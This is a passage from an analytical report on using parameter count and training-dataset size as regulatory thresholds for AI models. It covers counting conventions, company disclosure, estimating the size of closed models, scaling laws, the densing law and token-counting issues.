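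Pruning means removing parameters that contribute little, or setting them to zero. Erben and colleagues describe a pattern from the chip company Nvidia that sets half of the parameters in each small group to zero so that specialised hardware can skip them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters would have 800 million that are not zero, and a reported parameter count could mean either figure. If the developer deletes whole rows or layers, the count falls whether or not zeros are included. Heim and Koessler warn that pruning can reduce the count without necessarily reducing capability, so a developer just above a threshold could prune a finished model to get below it.

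Lower numerical precision should complicate the count less. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, and at that precision GPT-3 takes up about 350 gigabytes. Rounding every value to 4 bits reduces the file to about 88 gigabytes, but the model still has 175 billion parameters. However, software often packs several rounded values into one stored number, so a counting program that does not unpack them will report too few parameters.

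### Adapters and products with several models

An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes how an existing model behaves. In one common method, the developer leaves a large matrix unchanged, trains two thin ones, and adds their product to it. For a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix in GPT-3's attention layers, the thin matrices might be 12,288 × 8 and 8 × 12,288. Together they have about 197,000 parameters, compared with 151 million in the original. Adapters of this size for all four attention matrices in all 96 layers would have about 75 million parameters.

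A company that distributes only the adapter could say that its product has 75 million parameters. This would be misleading, since the adapter does nothing without the 175-billion-parameter model it modifies. The company could also merge the adapter's changes into the original matrices, which would leave the count at 175 billion. A parameter threshold alone doesn't specify whether regulators should count the adapter or the combined model.

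Products that route requests between models raise a similar problem. Suppose a chat service sends easy questions to a model with 8 billion parameters and hard ones to a model with 400 billion. Each model has its own count if the law regulates models, but the total might be 408 billion if it regulates the service. This resembles a mixture of experts, except that the service chooses a whole model for each request rather than blocks within a single model for each token.

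Developers can also combine separate models by using them as the starting point for a mixture of experts. Erben and colleagues recommend measuring the compute behind such a combination by the largest figure for any of the original models instead of the sum. They acknowledge that a developer might exploit this by combining many slightly smaller models. A total parameter count is harder to evade in this way, because the finished model contains all the experts.

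### What companies disclose

Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model. The published files normally list the dimensions of every matrix, so a short program can calculate the total without running the model.

Closed developers, which keep their parameter values private, seldom publish the count either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models. One of its 100 indicators covers basic properties, namely the model's input and output types, size, components and architecture. Judging by the published scores, six companies met it. Five (AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta) had released the weights of their flagship models, so outsiders could have counted the parameters anyway. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, was the only one of the eight closed developers to meet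 it.

Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on all four indicators about the model itself. Anthropic met one of the four, but apparently not the one that includes size. Because that indicator combines several properties, a company could fail it and still publish its parameter count, but this is probably rare. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, says the total parameter counts of the most capable closed models are almost always secret.

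Companies disclose training compute even less often. Only IBM and Writer told the index's team how much they had used for the final training run. Voluntary disclosure of any kind is an unreliable basis for a law. The summary page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% the year before.

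A regulator with legal powers, such as the AI Office under the AI Act, can ask the developer for the parameter count, but checking the answer is harder. Heim and Koessler rate parameter count highly for external verification, in the same category as training compute. Erben and colleagues are more cautious about methods that rely on a model's architecture, since developers may regard those details as trade secrets. A cloud company can help confirm how many chips a developer used without seeing the model, but it cannot confirm the parameter count that way.

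An inspector could run a counting program on the developer's computers and take away only the total. The inspector would also need evidence that the files counted were those of the model customers use. This is a concern even with open-weight models. Li cites a 2025 test by Gao and colleagues of 31 online services offering Meta's Llama models, in which 11 gave outputs that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published.

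### Estimating a closed model's size from outside

Researchers have several ways to estimate the size of a model they can only query. The usual one relies on price and speed, since larger models cost more to run. Li says these estimates are uncertain by a factor of two or more, because they depend on assumptions about the company's hardware and software.

Li's own method tests how many obscure facts a model knows. Earlier research suggests that a model can store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Storing the year an institution was founded takes about nine bits, or the capacity of a few parameters, and a model cannot work out the year through better reasoning. Li asked 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, dropped 89 as ambiguous, and compared the scores of 93 open-weight models with their known sizes. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold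 increase in parameters. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active ones did.

Li tested the method by leaving out each open model in turn and estimating its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90% prediction interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.2 times the estimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the method gives 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That range may be too narrow, because only two of the open models were anywhere near this size.

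Some errors are much larger. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters, but the method's estimate was 18 billion, perhaps because the model often declines to answer. Li's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and does not take it as evidence that the models shrank.

Nikolić measures how often a model correctly continues short passages from famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*, which almost every large training dataset contains. The method assumes that larger models memorise more of these passages. It aims to produce a lower bound on size, and the bound held for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models tested. A related test of which of two models is larger had precision and recall of around 90%. Both methods assume that the developer is not trying to distort the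 results. That assumption is reasonable in research but weak in enforcement, because a developer who wants its model to appear smaller could train it to make mistakes on the test passages.

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) instead tries to recover the architecture. Its tool, NightVision, uses a model's token probabilities and response time to estimate its width, depth and parameter count. The tests covered 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how well the tool would work on models with trillions.

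These methods could help a regulator notice that a declared count is wrong by a factor of ten. None is accurate enough to decide whether a model with an estimated 1.2 billion parameters is above a billion-parameter threshold.

### A definition that settles the hard cases

A drafter who wants to use parameter count could define it as follows.

> The parameter count of a model is the number of separate numerical values that training sets or adjusts and that help determine the model's output. A value that the model uses in several places counts once, and numerical precision does not affect the count. Values equal to zero count, and if a developer removes values after training, the earlier count still applies. All experts in a mixture of experts count, and the developer must also report how many parameters the model normally uses per token. Trained lookup tables, including the vocabulary table,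 count in full, but documents and databases that the model searches do not count. An adapter counts together with the model it modifies. Models that a product chooses between count separately, unless the developer trained them together.

The opening words exclude settings that a user changes after training, which the Massachusetts bill's definition seemed to include. The other choices all have drawbacks.

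Counting every expert treats DeepSeek-V3 as far larger than a conventional model with 100 billion parameters, although it uses about a third as many parameters per token. The second figure in item 1 would let an authority take this into account, but the developer partly decides what a model "normally" uses. Item 2 favours models that run the same layer many times. Counting every use would remove that advantage, but the count would then be closer to a measure of computation than of size.

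Under item 3, a lookup table that takes little compute could push a modest model over the threshold, while a small model with an excellent search engine would stay below it. Item 5 doesn't account for the damage that very coarse rounding can do to a model. This omission seems acceptable, since otherwise the same model would have a different legal size in every file format.

Item 4 probably has the most serious drawbacks. It prevents developers from trimming a model to escape the law, but a company that shrinks a large model to fit on a phone must keep reporting the original number. It also weakens the main advantage of parameter count, because anyone checking the figure now needs the developer's training records as well as the published files.

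Under item 6, a hobbyist's 75-million-parameter adapter counts as the same size as the model it modifies, so the law would need a separate rule to exempt people who make minor changes. Under item 7, a developer could avoid the threshold by training several specialised models separately, keeping each one below the limit, and offering them as a single product.

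## How well parameter count tracks what a model can do

A language model improves when its developer adds parameters and changes nothing else. Parameter count is a rough guide to capability among models available at the same time, and it works best when their sizes differ greatly. It is a poor guide for comparing models released several years apart, because developers keep getting the same performance from fewer parameters. The main exception is knowledge of obscure facts, which still depends closely on size.

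### The early evidence

The case for parameter count rests largely on the 2020 experiments of Kaplan and colleagues. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the vocabulary tables, and measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. When data was plentiful, the results followed a power law:

loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076,

where N is the parameter count. Each doubling of N cuts the loss by about 5%, and each tenfold increase cuts it by about 16%. Going from 150 million parameters to 1.5 billion, for example, lowers the loss from 2.74 to 2.30. In other words, the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token rises from about 6% to 10%.

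The trend held across six orders of magnitude, and the model's shape had little effect on loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Parameter count alone therefore seemed to be a good summary of an architecture.

However, Kaplan and colleagues kept almost everything else the same. Their models all learned from one collection of web text and normally trained on about 130 billion tokens each. A larger model does more arithmetic per token, so the larger models also used more training compute. The experiment therefore shows what a developer gains by adding parameters and the compute to train them, but it is of little help in comparing models from different companies. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) similarly notes that researchers usually fit scaling laws with the architecture and data held constant, and that the fitted numbers may not carry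 over to other designs.

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended, based on their results, that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much data. The large models of the next two years fit this recommendation. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and the Megatron-Turing model had 530 billion, yet all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. While the amount of data hardly varied, parameter count was also a fairly good measure of training compute, which probably made parameter count look more informative than it was.

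### Chinchilla

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind showed that these models were much too large for the amount of data used to train them. The researchers trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to look for the best split between parameters and data.

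1. They took models of fixed sizes, trained each for four different lengths of time, and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. A larger model could then process fewer tokens. Loss first fell with size and then rose again, so each budget had a best size.
3. They fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs.

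The first two methods gave a best parameter count that grows with about the square root of compute, and the formula gave a slightly lower rate. At the square-root rate, a developer with ten times the compute should make both the model and the training dataset about 3.2 times larger.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with Kaplan's advice to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments in training and normally shrinks as a run proceeds. Kaplan's team used one schedule for every run, so shorter runs performed worse than they could have. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also points out that Hoffmann's team included the vocabulary tables in its parameter counts, while Kaplan's team left them out.

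The formula from the third method is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens seen in training. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little data.

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally fitted were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart in Hoffmann's paper and found that the formula fit them badly. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding had also made the published constants less accurate.

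| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

At the scale of DeepMind's large models, the original constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants give about 20, in line with the other two methods. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data again and supports the correction. It also found that the uncertainty in the growth rate was more than forty times what the 2022 paper had reported. The main finding, that parameters and data should grow together, still holds.

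Hoffmann and colleagues tested that finding on a large scale. They trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters, 70 billion, and 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. The corrected formula gives these losses:

- Gopher: 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132 = 2.000
- Chinchilla: 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974

Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters lower its loss by 0.031, but its smaller dataset raises it by 0.057. A model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would need roughly two trillion parameters to match Chinchilla's loss.

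That small difference in loss came with a large difference in test results. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. It also beat the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing model on most of the tests given to both. Hoffmann and colleagues note that they had only two comparable runs at this scale. Chinchilla also used a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, so not all of its lead came from the different split between parameters and data. But the researchers had predicted the result before training Chinchilla, which makes it strong evidence that parameter count alone is misleading.

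### Why the link has loosened

Chinchilla's ratio is the best choice only for a developer who wants the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Most companies also have to run the model for their customers, and a smaller model costs less to run per token. Erdil (2024) argues in the Epoch AI article *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that demand after the release of ChatGPT made inference cost a major concern. Developers responded by overtraining, which means training a small model on far more data than is compute-optimal.

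Under the corrected formula, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on the compute-optimal 160 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 2.16. Training it on 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3, lowers the predicted loss to 2.02. A compute-optimal model would need about 33 billion parameters to match that. The overtrained model takes about five and a half times as much compute to train as the larger model, but only about a quarter as much to run. These figures are approximate because Hoffmann's team never trained a model on anything close to 15 trillion tokens. Still, parameter count does not distinguish the weaker 8-billion-parameter model from the stronger one.

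Distillation can also help a small model. In its simplest form, the developer trains the small model on explanations and worked answers written by a large one. Erdil thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading models of 2024 from OpenAI and Anthropic, were probably both distilled from something larger. But when Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, compared several open models with the larger ones they had been distilled or pruned from, only Google's Gemma 2 9B had more capability per parameter than its original. They suspect that the others had too little training after they were shrunk.

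Developers have also improved the training data. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the progress between Meta's first Llama model and Llama 3 to a larger, more carefully cleaned dataset. Better data lets a model of any size learn more from each token without changing its parameter count.

Reinforcement learning has further weakened the link between parameter count and capability. In a common form, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to correct answers. Like other fine-tuning, this leaves the parameter count unchanged. Many models trained this way write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which can make small size an advantage. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a 20-billion-parameter model can write ten times as many tokens as a 200-billion-parameter one with the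 same computation. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index of combined benchmarks has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason this way.

Run-time reasoning narrows the gap between large and small models but probably doesn't close it. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that larger reasoning models solve harder problems, although each added parameter helps less than the one before. Erdil expects a small model to fall behind a large one when both can reason at length, since the small model may lose track of a long argument or miss complex patterns.

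### Models available at the same time

Models released around the same time differ less in method, so parameter count should track capability better among them, and in some cases it does. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reviews the open-weight models released in January and February 2026. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the strongest at its release. It had a trillion parameters, 2.5 times as many as Trinity, from the American company Arcee, and 2.8 times as many as the older GLM-4.5. But Trinity only matched GLM-4.5, despite being newer and slightly larger.

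In other comparisons, parameter count tracks capability less well. When Erdil wrote in December 2024, the two best open-weight models on a widely used index had 123 billion and 70 billion parameters, although Meta had already released a Llama model with 405 billion. A few months later OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model that many people found disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI considered it worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, on the news site Transformer.

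A regulator could reasonably assume that a trillion-parameter model is more capable than a 5-billion-parameter one released in the same month. But there is little reason to expect a model to be better because it is only two or three times the size of another, unless both come from the same developer and generation. Models from one family share most of their data and methods, so comparing them is closer to the conditions in Kaplan's experiments.

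### Model size since GPT-4

Until 2023, the parameter counts of the best models grew quickly. Erdil puts GPT-1 at 117 million parameters, GPT-3 at 175 billion and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 1.8 trillion. If that trend had continued, the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Instead, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

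OpenAI and Anthropic had published neither figure, so Erdil estimated them from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. The original GPT-4 cost $60 per million, and its faster successor, GPT-4 Turbo, ran at only about 55 tokens per second. A model of GPT-4's size could hardly have matched GPT-4o's speed at such a low price on the chips then available. Erdil said the estimate for GPT-4o could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

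The knowledge test from Li, described in the previous section, suggests a smaller reduction. GPT-4 answered 68.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 65.4%. If scores change by 16 percentage points for each tenfold change in size, GPT-4o would be about 1.6 times smaller than GPT-4, rather than nine times. Both methods are rough, and GPT-4o may have learned more facts because it trained on more data. It is fairly clear that GPT-4o is smaller than GPT-4, but not by how much.

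Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, and put the chance that most of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4 at about 80%. Li's estimates for 2025 and 2026 are consistent with that forecast, putting several OpenAI and xAI models near 2 trillion parameters and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at about 3.5 trillion. But the analyst firm Omdia found that the parameter counts of frontier models have risen by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold in the previous two years (BizTechReports, 2026).

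Part of the reason is that some models were already enormous in 2021. Google's Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, had 1.7 trillion parameters, nearly as many as Erdil gives for GPT-4. Both models would have exceeded a threshold of a trillion parameters, although GPT-4 was far more capable.

### Small new models against large old ones

New models now regularly beat models many times their size on the same test, so a given number of parameters does not mark a fixed level of capability.

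| Test | Larger, older model | Smaller, newer model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Gopher, 280 billion (2021): 60.0% | Chinchilla, 70 billion (2022): 67.6% |
| MMLU, smallest model above 60% | 540 billion (2022) | 3.8 billion (2024) |
| Index of several benchmarks | GPT-4, about 1.8 trillion (2023) | Llama 3.3, 70 billion (2024): higher |
| GPQA Diamond | gpt-oss-120B, 120 billion (2025): 80.1% | Qwen3.5-9B, 9 billion (2026): 81.7% |
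| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.5-397B, 397 billion (early 2026): 76.2% | Qwen3.6-27B, 27 billion (April 2026): 77.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Qwen3.5-397B: 52.5% | Qwen3.6-27B: 59.3% |

The figures for the smallest model above 60% come from the AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, as reported by Scientific American. Erdil made the comparison with GPT-4. *Qwen3.5 Small tops mobile-sized open models* gives the results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks* gives the results on the last two tests, which measure programming and work at a computer's command line.

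Some of these wins are narrow. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the 9-billion-parameter model's lead is about three questions. The safer claim is that it matched a model thirteen times its size. Even a tie is awkward for a legal threshold, because the "tens of billions" in the revoked American executive order would have covered the larger model but not the smaller one.

The Qwen comparison also depends on whether one counts total or active parameters. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, notes that the older, larger model is a mixture of experts with only 17 billion active parameters. The newer model uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token, so it does more arithmetic per token despite being far smaller in total, with files of 56 gigabytes instead of 807. Because the newer model performed better, this case is strong evidence against a threshold based on total parameters,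 but it doesn't show that the developer achieved more with less computation per token.

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, found in April 2026 that open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, even with their reasoning mode turned off, scored about as well as the best reasoning models had less than a year earlier.

### The densing law

Xiao and colleagues tried to measure how quickly capability per parameter is improving. They defined a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size.

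1. They train six small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. A formula much like Chinchilla's then relates size and data to loss on the answers to benchmark questions.
2. They fit an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into a benchmark score. Very small models score no better than chance, so this step also uses larger, well-trained models.
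3. For the model they want to rate, they work backwards from its score to the number of parameters that a reference model trained on a trillion tokens would need to match it. This is the effective size.
4. They divide the effective size by the real parameter count. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

They applied this to 29 open base models (models without later fine-tuning) on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The first Llama model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while some models from 2024 reached about 3. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. An update reported in Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* covers models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months.

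The AI Index figures fit this rate surprisingly well. A fall from 540 billion parameters to 3.8 billion in about two years is a halving roughly every 3.4 months. However, the 540-billion-parameter model dates from a period when developers trained very large models on too little data, which makes the later progress look faster.

There are good reasons not to project this rate far ahead. A doubling every 3.5 months would be more than a thousandfold improvement in three years. Li illustrates the trend with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023 on MMLU, which is only a tenfold improvement, or a doubling about every 11 months. Xiao and colleagues say that the rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. They also warn that some developers' training data contains material similar to the test questions, which raises scores without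 making the model generally more capable. They left out fine-tuned models to reduce this problem, but many developers now add such material during the main training run.

The method also extrapolates from reference models of at most 800 million parameters to effective sizes of tens of billions. Because loss changes slowly with size, a small error in the loss becomes a large error in effective size.

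Density reflects longer training as well as better methods. The reference point is always a trillion tokens, so training a model on more than that raises its density. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens matches a 23-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion, so its density would be 2.9 even if its developer had improved nothing but the length of training. Longer training can't explain the whole trend, because the first Llama model scored below 0.1 despite training on 1.4 trillion tokens. Better data and methods must account for much of the rise, but some of it came from using more compute per parameter.

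These objections concern the speed of the trend more than its existence. Even the slower rate in Li's example is fast compared with the pace of legislation. At that rate, a law with a threshold of 10 billion parameters would, after three years, exempt models as capable as 100-billion-parameter models were when it passed. Lawmakers could lower the threshold regularly, but they would then need test results to set a threshold that was meant to replace testing.

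### What size still predicts

A model needs space to store facts that it cannot work out. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, measures that space in controlled experiments with facts such as a country's capital. Well-trained models stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter was rounded to 8 bits. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined, by the paper's estimate.

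The exact figure varies between experiments because shorter training, a different architecture or a lot of useless text in the dataset can all change how much a model stores. For *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. When trained on random data, which they could only memorise, the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar approach with very small models and random labels, and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. No single conversion rate applies to every model, but capacity grew in proportion to parameter count in all three studies.

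The same pattern appears in models that people use. In Li's test, parameter count explains 91% of the variation in scores among the open models, which came from 19 developers. An earlier study that Li cites put the figure at 98% within a single model family, BLOOM. Few other measures of capability follow size so closely across developers.

Li also checked whether newer models store more facts per parameter, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the densing law applied to facts, scores at a given size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. They rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Newer models refuse more often, which may have hidden a small improvement, but probably not a rise of 1.3 points a month.

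Li's explanation is that better training can compress skills, such as a general way to solve equations, but not isolated facts. Longer reasoning adds little for the same reason. Li tested 30 models with and without reasoning, and it raised their average score by 2.3 points but made no difference on the most obscure questions. OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which spend more computation on each answer, mostly scored only about one point higher than the standard versions.

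Parameter count is therefore a reasonable proxy for how much a model knows without looking anything up, even when comparing models released several years apart. This is less useful to a regulator than it sounds, because many models can now search the web or a database, so a small one can often find what it has not stored. Many of the abilities that worry lawmakers, such as finding flaws in software, also depend heavily on skills that developers have learned to fit into fewer parameters.

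## How dataset size is measured and what it predicts

Developers report the size of a training dataset in bytes, documents or tokens, and token counts for the same text can differ by a quarter or more depending on the tokenizer. Developers may count the text once, or count every token the model processed in training, including repeats. More data improves a model if nothing else changes, but the gain shrinks as the dataset grows. Most leading open models now train on more than ten trillion tokens, and at that scale dataset size is little help in ranking them by capability.

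### Bytes, documents and tokens

Bytes are the easiest unit to count. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, lists five released datasets in bytes, which total about 21.6 terabytes. At four or five bytes per token, that would be roughly 4.3 to 5.4 trillion tokens, but compressed files could hold several times more. Byte counts also depend on the writing system, because UTF-8, the usual encoding, uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Korean syllable.

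Document counts are less informative, because a document can be a forum comment or a long book. *Motif 3* (2026), which describes an open model with 314 billion parameters, reports that one stretch of about 262,000 tokens of training data contained 473 documents, an average of about 550 tokens each. A single long novel could fill most of that stretch.

Annex XIII of the AI Act gives tokens as an example of how to measure dataset size. Each developer chooses its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and some tokenizers fit more text into each token than others. Motif's tokenizer has single tokens for common word pairs such as "of the". Motif's developers measured the average number of bytes per token for several tokenizers. The table uses three of their results to estimate how many tokens 50 terabytes of text would contain.

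| Tokenizer | Bytes per token, English | Tokens in 50 TB of English | Bytes per token, Korean | Tokens in 50 TB of Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | 5.68 | 8.8 trillion | 5.31 | 9.4 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 4.73 | 10.6 trillion | 3.34 | 15.0 trillion |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.51 | 11.1 trillion | 4.03 | 12.4 trillion |

A threshold of 10 trillion tokens would therefore cover a developer that used Qwen's tokenizer on the English text but not one that used Motif's on the same text. No fixed conversion rate would solve this, because which tokenizer produces more tokens depends on the language. On Chinese text, Motif's produces more than Qwen's.

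A regulator could name one reference tokenizer for all developers. They would not need to reprocess their whole datasets, because a sample gives a fair estimate of the token count. Motif's developers used a sample of about 23 megabytes to estimate that their 12.5 trillion training tokens would come to more than 15 trillion under any of the four other tokenizers they tested.

### Unique tokens and tokens seen

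Suppose a developer trains a model on four passes through a dataset of 3 trillion unique tokens. The model processes 12 trillion tokens in total, and the developer could truthfully announce either number as the size of the training data. Training compute depends on the larger number, but repeating the text adds no new facts or styles for the model to learn from.

Developers often repeat only the parts of a dataset they value most during training. If they use 2 trillion tokens of web text once and half a trillion tokens of mathematics four times, the dataset has 2.5 trillion unique tokens and the model trains on 4 trillion.

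Even the number of unique tokens depends on how the developer defines a duplicate. A news agency story may appear on hundreds of websites with small changes, and a filter that removes only exact copies will keep most of them. Synthetic text, which another AI model writes, can also repeat existing material, and two of the *K2-Horizon* datasets include such rewrites. A rewritten page counts as new tokens but contains mostly old information, so a developer could double its count of unique tokens by paraphrasing everything once.

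The number of tokens in an image or a sound recording depends on how the model's designers divide it up. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives a combined total of about 15 trillion text and image tokens, which is hard to compare with a text-only count.

Post-training also makes dataset size confusing to measure. The figures that developers announce usually cover only the main training run. The model's own attempts at problems during reinforcement learning may also add up to a great many tokens. Nobody collected these attempts in advance, so a developer might reasonably leave them out of the dataset, even though they can change what the model can do.

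### What more data predicts

The scaling formula from the previous section includes a term for the extra loss caused by too little data. With the corrected constants, this term falls as follows.

| Tokens seen | Extra loss from limited data |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.06 |
| 100 billion | 0.20 |
| 1 trillion | 0.085 |
| 10 trillion | 0.037 |
| 30 trillion | 0.025 |

Each tenfold increase in data removes 57% of the remaining penalty. Going from 1 billion to 100 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.87, but going from 10 trillion to 30 trillion lowers it by only 0.012. A reduction that small still matters to a developer, since Chinchilla's loss was only 0.026 lower than Gopher's and it scored nearly eight points higher on MMLU. The last three rows are extrapolations because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to shorter training runs.

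Dataset size can therefore separate a serious model from a toy one, but it is a poor way to compare serious models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models trained with the same tokenizer and largely the same methods, V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens and V4-Pro on 33 trillion. Before post-training, Pro scored 55.2 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, and Flash scored 30.1. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Pro scored 73.5 and Flash scored 68.3. A 3% difference in data can hardly explain those gaps. The main reason is probably that Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash has 284 billion.

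### What repeated data is worth

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimate that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold. Developers therefore have a growing reason to reuse text, and the number of tokens processed in training, counting repeats, may increasingly exceed the number of unique tokens.

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues studied how repeating training data affects language models. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 8.7 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens of web text. In one set of runs, they kept the model size and the total number of tokens seen constant and varied only how much of the text was unique. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5%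 higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion.

Further passes helped less. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

effective data = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))),

where U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique data, and sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times. However long the training continues, the total never exceeds 16 times. For a run with sixteen passes, tokens seen would thus overstate the effective data by about half.

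In this formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful, so it leaves out overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to the number of extra passes multiplied by parameters per unique token, so repetition harms large models more than small ones.

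They tested the two formulas by training the model that each recommended for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations. The older formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes over the text, and the new one recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model did better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3 (perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better). Both models used the same text and the same compute, but ranking them by tokens seen would have put the weaker model first, because it saw 3.5 billion tokens and the better one saw 1.5 billion.

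In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeats directly by comparing each repeated run with runs on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, at four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and at about ten passes for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. Four passes is therefore not a universal limit, and the small models that companies like to sell, which are trained on many tokens per parameter, can probably tolerate more.

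Where Chai and Xiong could compare training on repeated text with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter of the repeated runs ended with a higher loss. They also compared runs with identical parameter counts, unique tokens and tokens seen. In the worst case, repeating each portion of the data several times in a row, instead of spreading the repeats across the run, raised the loss by 0.46 bits per byte. At four bytes per token, that is about 1.3 on the scale of the table above, more than the whole penalty for training on only a billion tokens. Token counts could not have revealed this difference because they were the same for both runs.

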